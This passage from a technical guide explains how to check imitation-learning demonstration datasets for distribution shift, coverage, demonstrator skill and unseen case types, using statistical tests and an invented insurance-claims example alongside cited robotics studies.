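The files may also differ in ways that the list of types doesn't cover. A two-sample test checks whether two random samples could plausibly have come from the same source. The simplest approach is to test one feature at a time. For a numerical feature such as the days a claim stayed open, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test finds the largest gap between the two samples' cumulative shares. If 80% of the demonstrations but only 55% of real claims closed within 30 days, the gap at 30 days is 25 percentage points. *Ensembling Shift Detectors* (2021) recommends correcting for the number of features tested. With 40 features and the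 usual threshold of 0.05, two would fail by chance on average, so the correction divides the threshold by 40, giving 0.00125.

Testing features separately will miss odd combinations. *Failing Loudly* (2018) describes a method that can find them, which is to train a classifier to tell the two datasets apart:

1. Take equal numbers of files from the demonstrations and the reference sample, and label each with its source.
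2. Train a classifier on most of them to predict the source, and test it on the rest.
3. Compare its accuracy with the 50% expected from guessing.
4. If it does better than chance can explain, read the files it was most confident about and find out which features it relied on.

A classifier's accuracy can look modest even when the demonstrations badly underrepresent one kind of case. Suppose the demonstrations contain a fifth of the fraud they should, and a classifier knows only the type of each invented claim. Its best strategy is to guess "demonstration" for every routine claim and "real work" for the others. It would be right about 90% of the demonstrations and 30% of the real claims, or 60% overall. On 200 test files, random guessing would do that well less than once in 300 tries, so the test would detect the difference.

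Conversely, a classifier could reach 100% because the recording software writes dates in a different format, which is why the fourth step matters most. The checker should remove such giveaways, retrain the classifier and see which features stand out next. If one is how long the claim stayed open, the 60-day rule is a likely cause.

The size of a difference is also a poor guide to the harm it does. *The Change that Matters in Discourse Parsing* (2022) warns that a large shift in the inputs may not hurt performance, while an imperceptible one can hurt it badly if the correct answers have changed. Suppose that after the recordings ended, the insurer lowered the amount handlers may approve alone. The claims would look the same, so a classifier that examines only the situations would find no difference, but some of the recorded actions would now be wrong.

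### Weighting and what it can't repair

When the demonstrations include the right types but in the wrong proportions, training can weight some files more than others. Each type's weight is its share of real work divided by its share of the demonstrations.

| Type of claim (invented figures) | Demonstrations | Real work | Weight | Files | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 90% | 70% | 0.78 | 900 | 700 |
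| Disputed | 8% | 20% | 2.5 | 80 | 200 |
| Suspected fraud | 2% | 10% | 5 | 20 | 100 |

When there is no list of types, the classifier can provide similar weights. If it gives a file probability D of coming from the reference sample, the file's weight is D/(1 − D). *Adversarial Learning for Feature Shift Detection and Correction* (2023) uses this formula to estimate how much more likely a case is in one dataset than in another. A suspected fraud is five times as common in real work, so D is 5/6 and the formula again gives 5. The weights are only as accurate as the classifier's probabilities, and they become extremely large when D is close to 1.

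Weighting makes the results less precise, since a few files have a large influence. The effective sample size estimates how many equally weighted files would give the same precision. It is the square of the total weight divided by the sum of the squared weights. In the example, that is 1,000,000 divided by about 1,544, or about 648, so the insurer's 1,000 files give roughly the precision of 648 when used to estimate an average over real claims.

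That overall figure makes the fraud data look better than it is, because there are still only 20 fraud files, each counted five times. Behaviour cloning also learns from individual steps, so longer files count for more, and the fraud files are by far the longest. After weighting, the 20 files make up about 38% of the total training weight, so one investigator's odd habits could strongly affect the agent.

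The reference sample also adds uncertainty. With 50 frauds among 500 claims, the true share could easily be between about 7.4% and 12.6%, so the correct weight could be between 3.7 and 6.3.

Weighting by type also assumes that the cases within each type resemble real ones. *MAGDiff* (2023) uses the term "label shift" for a change in the proportions of the categories that leaves the distribution of cases within each category the same. The invented fraud files violate this assumption if all 20 involve cars. If half of real fraud concerns homes, weighting would give car fraud 10% of the total, twice its real share, and staged burglaries would still have none because there are no files to weight. Types that appear in neither sample need a different kind of estimate.

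### Comparing demonstrators with one another

Differences between demonstrators can look like differences between cases. If one handler worked on 14 of the 20 invented frauds, the checker can't tell from the data whether her methods suit fraud or are just her habits. The checker can test this directly by giving the same 30 files to every handler and comparing their decisions. If that is impractical, the checker can train a policy on everyone except one handler and see how well it predicts that handler's actions. Poor predictions may mean that the handler is less skilled, has harder cases or knows something the others don't, so someone has to read the handler's files to find out which.

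*Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (Beliaev, Shih and colleagues, 2022) introduced a method that estimates skill from the demonstrations alone, provided each is labeled with who gave it. The method learns one policy for the task and an expertise level for each person, from 0 (choosing actions at random) to 1 (following the policy exactly). For example, if there are four possible actions and the policy always chooses a particular one, a person with expertise 0.8 would take that action with probability 0.8 + 0.2/4, or 0.85. Training fits the policy and the expertise levels together to the recorded actions, so actions by people with low estimated expertise have less influence on the policy.

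The researchers tested this on a task in which a robot arm places a square nut on a rod, using 100 demonstrations from each of three pairs of operators. With only the weakest pair's data, a standard form of behaviour cloning succeeded 39.3% of the time and the new method 46.7%. With only the best pair's data, the rates were 66.0% and 72.7%. With all 300 demonstrations, both methods reached 78.0%. Because the full set is three times as large, the comparison doesn't isolate the value of the weaker operators' demonstrations, but it gives no reason to discard them automatically.

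They also estimated the skill of chess players from endgames, after sorting the players into five groups by rating. The estimates rose with rating, from 0.9207 for the weakest group to 0.9329 for the strongest, although the top two groups differed by only 0.0001.

A demonstrator's expertise level can also vary with the situation. In a simulated test, three demonstrators were each skilled at a different one of three tasks and close to random at the other two. The learned policy scored 0.70 on average, against 0.44 for the best demonstrator. When all three demonstrators were skilled at every task, the policy scored 0.89, slightly below their 0.94.

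The main limitation for a checker is that the model treats weakness as randomness. A handler who consistently refuses valid claims from one region isn't acting randomly, and if all the handlers do this, the method will learn it as expert behaviour. The theory also assumes that every demonstrator has some chance of meeting every situation, which is false if only one team investigates fraud. The estimates are best used to decide whose files to read first.

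### Oversampling on purpose

A dataset can depart from real frequencies without being faulty. Some situations are so rare, or mistakes in them are so serious, that a random sample would contain too few examples to learn from. *RaC* (2025) treats recovery as a separate skill and has people demonstrate it deliberately, instead of waiting for mistakes to occur. *Zeva-Ego* chose 4,439 hours from Egocentric-10K by sampling within tasks.

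Suppose the insurer replaces its dataset with 400 routine claims, 300 disputed ones and 300 suspected frauds. The weights that restore the real proportions are now 1.75, 0.67 and 0.33, and the effective sample size is about 719, still well below 1,000, even though the insurer has 15 times as many fraud files as before. A checker who judged datasets by effective sample size alone would mark this one down, even though collecting more fraud files was sensible.

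Oversampling can do harm when the right action isn't clear from the claim file. For example, the combination of a missing receipt and a recent policy might be five times as common in fraudulent claims as in honest ones. The probability that a claim with this evidence is fraudulent then depends on how common fraud is among all claims.

| Share of fraud in the training files (invented figures) | Probability of fraud given the evidence |
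|---|---|
| 2%, as in the original dataset | 9% |
| 10%, as in real work | 36% |
| 50%, after heavy oversampling | 83% |

An agent trained on the last mix would tend to refer such claims for investigation, although nearly two in three are honest, while one trained on the original mix would let too many through. If the evidence were ten thousand times as common in fraudulent claims as in honest ones, all three mixes would give a probability above 99% and oversampling would do little harm. Oversampling is therefore safest when the right action is obvious, as when a mug is visibly slipping, and needs to be corrected with weights when the evidence is ambiguous.

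To make that correction possible, the collector should record its sampling rate for each type and why it chose that rate. Anyone who later tests the system also needs those rates, because the system's score will depend on the mix of cases in the test. If the collector can't supply the rates, a checker has little basis for concluding that the departure from real frequencies was deliberate.

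## Measuring how much of the range the demonstrations cover

When a checker has a list of situations, the measured coverage depends heavily on whether they count single conditions or combinations of them. A dataset can include suspected frauds, large claims and claims in Turkish, yet contain no large suspected fraud in Turkish. Without a usable list, a checker can still measure how far real cases lie from the nearest demonstration, or how much the demonstrations differ from one another. These measures are useful only if higher coverage goes along with better performance by the trained system, and the evidence for that is recent and fairly thin.

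### Values, pairs and full combinations

Suppose the checker describes every file in the invented claims dataset by four factors: its class (routine, disputed or suspected fraud), how the customer reported the claim (phone, online or paper), the customer's language (English, Spanish, Polish or Turkish) and the amount claimed (small, medium or large). Together, the factors have 13 values.

Value coverage is the share of these values that appear in at least one demonstration. Pairwise coverage is the share of value pairs from different factors that appear together in at least one demonstration. The four factors form six pairs, which give 9 + 12 + 9 + 12 + 9 + 12 = 63 value pairs. Full-combination coverage is the share of all combinations of one value per factor that appear in at least one demonstration, and there are 3 × 3 × 4 × 3 = 108 such combinations.

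Now suppose the 1,000 files break down like this:

- Routine claims in English and Spanish came through every channel and in every amount band.
- Routine claims in Polish and Turkish were all small, and customers made all of them online.
- Disputed claims came through every channel and in every amount band, but all were in English.
- Suspected frauds were all medium-sized phone claims in English.

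All 13 values appear, so value coverage is 100%. The pairs look worse.

| Factors (invented figures) | Possible pairs | Pairs present | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class and channel | 9 | 7 | Fraud reported online or on paper |
| Class and language | 12 | 6 | Disputes and fraud in any language but English |
| Class and amount | 9 | 7 | Small and large frauds |
| Channel and language | 12 | 8 | Polish and Turkish by phone or on paper |
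| Channel and amount | 9 | 9 | Nothing |
| Language and amount | 12 | 8 | Medium and large claims in Polish and Turkish |
| All | 63 | 45 | 18 pairs |

Pairwise coverage is therefore 71%. The files contain 30 of the 108 full combinations, or 28%. Twenty of these are for routine claims, nine for disputed claims and one for suspected fraud. Value coverage did not show that all the fraud cases had the same combination of values.

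The missing pairs are also the easiest of these results to act on. In this dataset, the 18 missing pairs account for all 78 missing combinations, since each missing combination contains at least one missing pair.

Cheng, Nührenberg and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Dependability Metrics for Neural Networks*, proposed pairwise coverage for driving data. Their example has three kinds of weather, three road surfaces and two road shapes, which make 21 pairs of conditions from different categories. One recording of a straight stone road in sunshine and another of a curved tarmac road in rain cover six pairs, or 29%. A third recording, of a curved mud road under cloud, adds three more, bringing coverage to 43%.

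Pairs are attractive because their number stays manageable. With 20 conditions of five values each, there are 4,750 pairs but about 95 trillion full combinations. But the method requires someone to label every recording by every condition, and Cheng and colleagues did not test whether higher pairwise coverage leads to better driving.

Full pairwise coverage also takes few demonstrations. In the claims example, 12 well-chosen files could contain all 63 pairs, and only four of those files would have to be suspected frauds. They would still leave out 96 of the 108 combinations, so a policy could fail on any case that depends on three conditions at once, such as a large fraudulent claim made on paper.

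Random collection is much less efficient because rare values seldom occur together. If 2% of files are suspected frauds, 1% are in Turkish and the two are unrelated, the insurer would have to record about 5,000 files to expect one suspected fraud in Turkish. It would do better to search for such files deliberately.

### Weighting the count by how often cases occur

All the counts so far give the same weight to a combination that occurs daily and one that occurs once a decade. To account for frequency, the checker can take a random sample of real claims and find the share whose combination appears in the demonstrations. Suppose the checker does this with the reference sample of 500 claims from the previous section.

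| Class (invented figures) | Claims in the sample | Claims in a recorded combination | Coverage, counting probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 350 | 340 | 97% |
| Disputed | 100 | 70 | 70% |
| Suspected fraud | 50 | 5 | 10% |
| All | 500 | 415 | 83% |

The same dataset now scores 83%, compared with 28% when every combination counts equally. The higher figure better indicates how often the agent will handle familiar kinds of claims, but it is high mainly because most claims are routine. An insurer that cares about fraud also needs the 10% figure.

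Impossible combinations can instead make coverage look lower than it is. If the insurer has no Polish or Turkish phone line or paper form, four of the 18 missing pairs and 36 of the 108 full combinations are impossible. Removing them raises pairwise coverage to 76% and full-combination coverage to 42%. The checker should ask for evidence that a combination is impossible, such as the lack of a form in that language, because possible combinations can also be missing from the dataset.

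### What a thousand hours of driving covered

Schallau and colleagues measured coverage on a much larger scale, using the tree of driving features described earlier. They simulated 100 five-minute drives, each with a random map, time of day and weather, and up to 200 vehicles on the road. They analysed every drive from each vehicle's perspective, treating each in turn as the car under test. This gave them 113,767 segments, equivalent to 1,104 hours of driving.

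| Features included in the tree | Coverage, counting scenario classes |
|---|---|
| Roads, lanes and signs | 100% |
| Environment and traffic density | 97% |
| Pedestrians crossing, in each environment | Over 90% |
| Other road users | 72% |
| Roads, lanes, signs and other road users | 48% |
| All features | 26% |

The smallest of these trees was complete after 12,233 segments, and the other 101,000 or so added nothing to it. The full tree still had 3,702 classes that no segment had filled. The tree gives only an upper limit on the number of classes, so some of those classes may be impossible, and the true coverage could be higher than 26%.

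Even among the classes that did appear, the number of segments varied widely. For the tree that combined roads with other road users, 15 of the 175 observed classes held 85,120 segments, about three-quarters of the total. A class with one segment counts as covered just like one with 11,000, so a coverage figure should come with the number of examples in each class, or at least the number of classes below a stated minimum.

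A list of 3,702 missing classes is too long to be useful, so Schallau and colleagues looked for pairs of features that never occurred together. These included overtaking with a red light, and heavy traffic with a stop sign. The rarity of overtaking explained many of the gaps. It occurred in only 0.25% of the segments on multi-lane roads (about 50), and all five of the unseen combinations of road users' behaviour on those roads involved it. Filling these gaps requires more examples of overtaking, which further ordinary driving would supply very slowly.

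The number of segments also overstates the amount of independent evidence. All 113,767 came from 100 drives, so they contain only 100 samples of the weather. Recordings of human work can have the same weakness when hundreds of demonstrations come from one handler's week or one person's kitchen.

### Distance from real cases to the nearest demonstration

Labelling cases by hand is slow, and the labels only include differences that somebody thought of. Cheng and colleagues suggested instead counting the on/off combinations that occur in each pair of units in the neural network. Each pair has four possible combinations, so a layer of 256 units has 130,560. But people usually can't interpret a pair of units, so a low count gives them little idea of what to record next.

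A more readable approach uses an embedding, which is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from a case. The network produces similar lists for cases it has learned to treat as similar, so each case becomes a point in space and similar cases lie close together. A checker can then measure coverage as follows:

1. Draw a random sample of real cases from the place where the system will work.
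2. Compute embeddings for these cases and for the demonstrations with the same network.
3. For each real case, find the distance to the nearest demonstration.
4. Choose the largest distance at which two cases still call for the same handling.
5. Report the share of real cases that have a demonstration within that distance, and read the cases that are furthest away.

In symbols, if f(x) is the embedding of a real case x and f(z) that of a demonstration z, the distance for x is

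d(x) = the smallest value of ‖f(x) − f(z)‖ over all demonstrations z

and coverage at threshold r is the share of real cases for which d(x) is at most r. This counts probability, because the real cases are a random sample.

Suppose an embedding has only two numbers, and three demonstrations lie at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1).

| Real claim (invented) | Embedding | Distance to the nearest demonstration |
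|---|---|---|
| Dented car door | (1, 0.2) | 0.2 |
| Stolen car radio | (0, 0.5) | 0.5 |
| Broken window at home | (1, 1) | 1.0 |
| Luggage lost abroad | (4, 4) | 5.0 |

Coverage is 75% with a threshold of 1 and 50% with a threshold of 0.5. The right threshold can't be derived mathematically. One way to choose it is to show experts pairs of claims, ask whether both claims in each pair need the same handling, and find the distance that best separates the pairs that do from those that don't. The checker should choose the threshold before measuring coverage and also report coverage at a few other thresholds.

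The experts' answers are also a check on whether the embedding ignores a difference that matters. In *Diversity You Can Actually Measure*, Sirigiri, de Lara and colleagues (2026) recorded a robot opening a drawer under five kinds of lighting. Their measure did not distinguish between the five, so a dataset recorded under only one could have scored as well as theirs. They think the main reason is that image embeddings may not register a change in overall brightness.

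Insurance fraud is a particularly difficult case. Someone who stages a burglary tries to make the claim look genuine, so its embedding may well lie close to those of hundreds of honest claims, even though the right action is completely different. Embedding a whole file can also obscure the one moment that matters, such as a change of bank details, among pages of ordinary correspondence. Splitting the files at each decision would help with this second problem, but not with fraudulent claims that resemble honest ones.

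### The effective number of distinct demonstrations

The Vendi score estimates how many distinct items a dataset effectively contains, and it doesn't require a sample of real cases. It is calculated from the similarity between each pair of items, on a scale from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical).

For n demonstrations, the checker puts the similarities into a table K with n rows and n columns, divides every entry by n, and computes the eigenvalues of the result. Eigenvalues are numbers that summarise a square table. Here they add up to 1 and behave roughly like the shares of the dataset that belong to separate groups of similar items. If λ stands for an eigenvalue, the score is

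Vendi score = exp(−Σ λ ln λ)

The sum, including its minus sign, is the dataset's entropy, which is highest when the shares are equal. The score is 1 when all the demonstrations are identical and n when no two have anything in common.

Suppose a dataset has two demonstrations of lifting mugs, with a similarity of 0.8, and one of lifting a wine glass, with a similarity of 0 to both. The rows of K are (1, 0.8, 0), (0.8, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The eigenvalues of K/3 are 0.600, 0.067 and 0.333, which give a score of 2.35. If the two mug demonstrations were identical, the score would be 1.89. This is less than the number of distinct demonstrations, 2, because one of them would make up two-thirds of the data.

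Because the score depends on proportions, it is a poor measure of coverage on its own. Suppose that invented claims of the same class are identical and claims of different classes have nothing in common.

| Dataset (invented figures) | Vendi score |
|---|---|
| 900 routine, 80 disputed, 20 suspected fraud | 1.46 |
| The same, plus 300 pet insurance claims | 2.29 |
| 700 routine, 200 disputed, 100 suspected fraud, as in real work | 2.23 |
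| 400 routine, 300 disputed, 300 suspected fraud | 2.97 |

The pet insurance claims raise the score by more than half, but if the agent will never handle pet insurance, they add nothing to its coverage. A dataset that exactly matches real work scores lower than one with heavy oversampling. The score measures spread among the demonstrations, whereas coverage is measured against a range of situations defined outside the dataset. Robotics papers sometimes use "coverage" to mean spread, so readers should check which one a paper means.

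### Whether broader datasets train better policies

Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *DISCODEMO*, compared the Vendi score with the success of trained policies. Seven programs generated demonstrations in simulation for four tasks: putting a banana in a bowl, stacking two cubes and inserting pegs of two shapes. One program followed a scripted plan, two adapted human demonstrations, and four used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. Each supplied 3,000 successful demonstrations per task. The researchers trained the same robot-control model on each dataset and tested each trained policy in 150 simulated trials.

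To compare two demonstrations, the researchers described the paths of the object and the robot's gripper in each one with a list of 112 numbers, then computed a similarity that falls as the distance between the two lists grows. They computed one score, which they call coverage, for samples of the whole dataset and another for runs that all started from the same scene. The table gives the rank correlation of each score with the success rate. A rank correlation of 1 means the datasets come in the same order on both measures, and 0 means the two orders are unrelated.

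| Task | Spread of the whole dataset | Spread from one fixed scene |
|---|---|---|
| Banana in bowl | 0.86 | 0.68 |
| Stacking cubes | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| Round peg | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Second peg | 0.43 | 0.18 |
| Average over the tasks | 0.50 | 0.39 |

All the correlations are positive, but there are only seven datasets. Two unrelated rankings of seven items would have a correlation of at least 0.79, positive or negative, about one time in 20. Only two of the results for the whole dataset reach that level, and Park and colleagues call the individual figures noisy. The datasets also differed in ways other than spread. For instance, those adapted from human demonstrations had inherited some roundabout movements, which could have hurt the policies. In the cube task, one of these datasets had the highest spread on both measures, but the policy trained on it succeeded in 42.0% of trials, compared with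 56.7% for the best policy.

A better-controlled comparison in the same study used one generator with and without a reward for finding varied solutions. Without the reward, the trained policies succeeded in 40% of simulated trials on average, and with it in 62%. On a real robot, with 20 trials per task, the figures were 39% and 78%. Both cases used the same number of demonstrations, so quantity can't explain the gain. But when the researchers increased the reward further, the generator completed the task less reliably and the policies eventually got worse. The best setting also varied from task to task.

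Sirigiri and colleagues report much stronger correlations, from 0.74 to 1.00, between the entropy of a robot dataset and the success of the policy trained on it. Their similarity measure compares the shape of two whole runs, including the camera images, and ignores differences in speed. However, the datasets were subsets of different sizes. Larger subsets tend to have higher entropy and to train better policies, so the correlation would probably be high even if variety had no effect.

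Their comparisons between subsets of the same size are more informative. The researchers chose one subset to maximise variety and the other at random. On an easy task, moving a can, varied subsets did better even with few demonstrations. On a harder task, fitting a nut over a peg, varied subsets did little better with few demonstrations and slightly better with more, mainly when the demonstrators were skilled. On the hardest, a transport task, varied subsets did about as well as random ones or slightly worse until there were many demonstrations.

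They suggest the explanation is density, the number of demonstrations of roughly the same thing. A hard manoeuvre may take many similar examples to learn, and a small varied subset has only one or two of each. This hypothesis fits the results and is another reason to set a minimum number of examples before calling a class covered.

In three of their four experiments on a real arm, the varied subset also trained a better policy than the full dataset. That may be partly luck, since they took each policy's best score from 20 points during training. In one of the real tasks, the demonstrators had placed a marker at five positions but favoured the left side, and the method evened out the proportions without being given the intended positions.

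These experiments all used robot arms, and most took place in simulation. An insurer could run a small version with its own files by training one agent on 300 files that cover 45 of the 63 pairs and another on 300 files that cover only 30 pairs. Both sets would have the same shares of routine, disputed and fraudulent claims, and the insurer would test both agents on the same real claims.

### When equal coverage gives unequal results

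Two datasets can cover the same situations and still train very different policies. In *ONEDEMO*, Qian, Hu and colleagues (2026) started with one demonstration of each of nine two-armed tasks. Their program learned to adjust each demonstration to new object positions, and they used the program to generate 1,000 successful demonstrations per task. They compared the resulting dataset with DexMimicGen, an existing dataset of the same size.

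One study measured coverage as the range that contains 95% of the values of each position and angle the task varies, then divided the figure for its new demonstrations by the figure for DexMimicGen's. The ratio was between 0.990 and 1.016 for all nine tasks and averaged 1.003. Yet policies trained on the new demonstrations succeeded 99.6% of the time, while the DexMimicGen team had reported 76.3% for the same type of policy.

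Qian and colleagues offer a possible explanation. The robot's movements relative to the objects varied less in their data than in DexMimicGen's on every task, and one consistent way of doing a task may be easier for a policy to learn. They did not test this by changing consistency alone. The 76.3% also comes from an earlier paper, so some of the gap could be due to differences in how the two teams worked.

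Their coverage measure is also quite weak. Like value coverage, it checks one condition at a time, so it can't detect a missing combination of positions. It also can't detect a gap in the middle of a range, and it doesn't measure coverage of strategies. In a separate set of tasks, two required the robot to use its left arm in some scenes and its right arm in others. For these two, one demonstration was no longer enough, and the researchers had to supply one for each arm.

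This result seems to conflict with that of Park and colleagues, whose policies improved when the demonstrations contained more varied solutions, but the two teams used different policies and tasks, so both could be right. Varied solutions take the robot through more situations, which can help it when it drifts off course. They can also pair one situation with several actions, as with the full and empty mugs. A checker should therefore measure variety in situations, which is usually welcome, separately from variety in the actions taken in each situation, and should look for an explanation when the actions vary widely.

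Successful demonstrations can also do harm, as the repetitive software repairs did. Sirigiri and colleagues cite *Data Quality in Imitation Learning* (Belkhale, Cui and Sadigh, 2023) for the finding that collecting more demonstrations can add redundant or damaging behaviour, even when every demonstration achieves its goal.

### Counting only demonstrations worth imitating

A badly handled claim fills a gap in a coverage table as well as a properly handled one. Measures of variety can even score bad demonstrations higher than good ones. Bedi (2026) found this in *Auditing Demonstration Curation Metrics*, which tested seven automatic scores for demonstrations. He simulated a robot that picks up an object and carries it to a goal, and spoiled 40% of the demonstrations. In one version of the dataset, the spoiled demonstrations had small faults, such as shaking or ending early. In the other, the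 robot dropped the object on the way.

One of the scores treats more variation in the actions as a sign of quality. It ranked almost every demonstration with a small fault above every clean one, because it counted the noise from shaking as variety.

Dropping the object was harder to detect. None of the five scores that used only the actions did noticeably better than guessing, and some did much worse. The two that also used where the arm and the object went detected the fault. The better of these, which compared each demonstration with its nearest neighbours in the dataset, rated a clean demonstration above a spoiled one 86% of the time.

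Selecting demonstrations with the scores that detected the fault recovered only part of the lost performance. Policies trained on the spoiled dataset succeeded in 36.0% of trials, and those trained on clean demonstrations in 62.7%. Keeping the demonstrations that ranked best on the nearest-neighbour score raised the rate to 48.0%, which recovers 45% of the difference (about a third, according to Bedi's text). Using the other score that detected the fault raised it only to 37.3%. All the policies were trained on 150 demonstrations, so the number of examples doesn't explain these results.

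The study is small, with one simulated task and three training runs per condition. Bedi also chose the faults so that one kind would show in the actions and the other mainly in the path, which makes some of the failures unsurprising. The study does show that a score can be reliable for one kind of fault and misleading for another. It is not evidence against measuring coverage of situations, since the scores based on situations were the ones that worked.

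*An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning* (Sojib, Arthanat and Begum, 2026) ranks demonstrations by smoothness, meaning how little rapid back-and-forth movement they contain. The metric was tested on a dataset in which each demonstration has a quality rating from 1 to 3. In a can-moving task, discarding the lowest-ranked half left demonstrations with an average rating of 2.53, compared with 1.99 for a random half and 2.67 for the best possible half. In Bedi's test, however, a different smoothness score ranked the demonstration with the dropped object above the clean one about three times in four.

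Both results make sense. Smoothness helps identify beginners because their movements are jerky, but a smooth run can still fail, for example if the robot drops an object. Sojib and colleagues deliberately left task completion out of their score. Filtering by smoothness could also remove recoveries, which often involve an abrupt correction.

Claims handling has no equivalent of a steady hand, so someone who knows the work has to judge whether the recorded actions were acceptable. The checker can start with the classes that have few examples, where one bad file makes the most difference, rather than reading all 1,000 files. Suppose an investigator reads the 20 invented fraud files and finds that the handler paid the claim before referring it in six of them. Pairwise coverage is still 71%, but the agent has only 14 good examples of handling suspected fraud, all of them medium-sized phone claims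 in English.

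## Estimating how much of the skill was never recorded

Measuring coverage against a list won't reveal types that nobody thought to list, but how often each type appears in the demonstrations gives some evidence about them. If many types appear in only one demonstration each, the dataset has probably missed others by chance. If every type appears dozens of times, any missing types are probably rare.

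A sample's missing mass is the total probability of all the types that don't appear in it. Estimating it requires only a rule for deciding whether two demonstrations are of the same type, not a list of types.

### Counting the types that appear once

Suppose a checker applies such a rule to the 1,000 invented claims files and finds 62 types, of which 18 appear in only one file and 9 in exactly two. Suppose also, for now, that the files are a random sample of the insurer's claims, although the comparison with real work showed that they aren't.

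The Good-Turing estimate of missing mass is the number of types seen exactly once divided by the number of demonstrations:

missing mass ≈ 18 / 1,000 = 1.8%

If the insurer receives 50,000 claims a year, about 900 of them would belong to types that appear in none of the demonstrations.

This works because each file, when removed from the dataset, can be treated as a new claim that arrives after the other 999. Its type would be missing from those 999 only if the file was the only example of that type, which is true of 18 of the 1,000 files. So about 1.8% of new claims should be of an unseen type. *Concentration of the missing mass in metric spaces* (2022) describes the estimator this way, as a crude guess from one removed case that becomes steadier when averaged over all cases.

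The algebra gives the same answer. A type that makes up a share p of all claims is absent from n files with probability (1 − p)^n, so on average it adds p(1 − p)^n to the missing mass. It appears exactly once with probability np(1 − p)^(n − 1), so after division by n it adds p(1 − p)^(n − 1) to the estimate on average. The first quantity is the second multiplied by 1 − p, which is close to 1 for a rare type, so the estimate is slightly too high on average. *Optimal Discovery with Probabilistic Expert Advice* (Bubeck, Ernst and Garivier, 2013) shows that this average excess is at most 1/n, or a tenth of a percentage point with 1,000 files.

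Alan Turing devised the formula while working on the Enigma cipher during the Second World War, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. *Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator* (Chang, Grabchak and Zhang, 2025) reports that Turing had a simple justification for it, but Good later forgot the details and had to supply another.

### How far off the estimate could be

Eighteen is a small count, and a different 1,000 files might have contained 12 or 25 such types. Chang and colleagues compared several ways to put a 95% interval around the estimate. If f1 is the number of types seen once and f2 the number seen twice, one of the simplest is

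f1/n ± 1.96 × √(f1 + 2 × f2) / n

For the invented claims, the square root is √36, or 6, so the interval runs from 0.6% to 3.0%. In simulations, this interval often contained the true missing mass about as often as it should, but it could perform badly when very few types appeared once or twice. Chang and colleagues got better results by using a different formula when the square root was below 2. That formula also gives a sensible answer when no type appears exactly once, with an upper limit of 0.37% on the missing mass for 1,000 files.

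Both formulas are approximations whose accuracy depends on how common the various types are. Bubeck and colleagues give a limit that holds whatever the frequencies. With probability at least 1 − δ,

missing mass ≤ f1/n + (1 + √2) × √(ln(4/δ) / n)

For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05, and with 1,000 files the second term is 16.0 percentage points.

| Claims dataset (invented figures) | Missing mass | Claims a year, out of 50,000 |
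|---|---|---|
| Good-Turing estimate | 1.8% | 900 |
| Approximate 95% interval | 0.6% to 3.0% | 300 to 1,500 |
| Guaranteed 95% upper limit | 17.8% | 8,900 |

The guaranteed limit is ten times the estimate. The insurer would need about 79,000 files to bring the added margin down to 1.8 points. Chang and colleagues found that intervals with this kind of guarantee contained the true value nearly 100% of the time instead of 95%, so they are wider than necessary. One such interval, from 2000, excludes no values until the sample is well above 5,000.

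The guarantee is weak because it has to allow for the least favourable frequencies. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (Rajaraman, Thangaraj and Suresh, 2017) shows that with 1,000 samples, the typical (root-mean-square) error of the Good-Turing estimate can reach about 2.5 percentage points, and that no other estimator could guarantee less than about 1.6. The paper's bad case has more types than samples, all equally common. A dataset in which 62 types account for 1,000 files has far fewer types than samples, and the paper's formula gives a typical error of only 0.6 points for it. The approximate interval is therefore probably the better guide here, but a checker who quotes it should say that it isn't a guarantee.

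A more refined estimator would not help the insurer much. *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) proposes one designed to have less bias than Good-Turing, but in this example Good-Turing's bias is far smaller than the error due to chance.

Chance matters most when someone uses the estimate to decide when to stop collecting. *An interpretable Good–Turing restart criterion for k-means++* (2026), which is about when to stop rerunning a clustering program, warns that a rule based on the estimate alone can stop too early because the estimate varies so much in small samples. An insurer that wants a missing mass below 1% would be safer to keep recording until the top of the interval falls below 1%.

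### How many types are missing

Missing mass doesn't show whether those 900 claims belong to two unseen types or two hundred. The Chao1 estimate, named after the statistician Anne Chao, gives an approximate minimum for the number of unseen types:

unseen types ≥ f1² / (2 × f2) = 18² / (2 × 9) = 18

To see how the formula works, suppose all the rare types are equally common, each appearing λ times on average in a dataset of this size. The numbers of rare types that appear zero times, once and twice should then be in the ratio 1 : λ : λ²/2. With 18 types seen once and nine seen twice, λ is 1, so about 18 types should be unseen. If the rare types differ in frequency, the unseen ones will tend to be the rarest and there will be more of them than the formula gives, so the result is a minimum.

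The invented insurer therefore has at least about 80 types of claim. Its demonstrations include at most about 78% of these types, though the types they include account for about 98% of claims. If the insurer's own list had only 75 types, the estimate would suggest that at least five were missing from it. These numbers are rough because they depend heavily on the count of types seen twice. If that count were 5 instead of 9, the estimate would be 32 unseen types instead of 18.

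The same reasoning gives an estimate of what further recording would add. If each of the 18 unseen types makes up 0.1% of claims, another 1,000 random files would contain about 11 of them, and the next 1,000 only about four more. The number of files needed can rise much faster when some types are far rarer than others. *NOVA* (Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard, 2026), a study of AI systems that search for new results, assumes that a type's frequency falls as a power of its rank. If the power is 2, finding twice as many distinct results takes four times as many attempts.

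### Experience from software testing

Software testers have used these estimates on a much larger scale. A fuzzer feeds a program huge numbers of generated inputs to try to expose faults. When it finds nothing for a week, the tester needs to know how likely it is that a fault remains. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) compares this to the problem ecologists face when they sample insects in a rainforest and want to know how many species they missed. It treats each input as an insect and each path through the program as a species.

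Böhme tried the ecologists' estimators on six open-source programs, over a total of 8.2 months of fuzzing. The estimates had reasonably low bias and improved as the number of inputs grew. This is encouraging because the estimators assume random sampling, and his fuzzer violates that assumption by choosing new inputs partly by what earlier ones uncovered. However, he calls the study preliminary, and a fuzzer can run far more inputs than a company can record demonstrations.

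His framework also allows one input to belong to several species, which suits demonstrations that the checker has divided into moments. The checker counts how many files each kind of moment appears in. If 40 kinds each appear in only one of the 1,000 invented files, the estimated average number of new kinds in the next file is 40/1,000, or 0.04.

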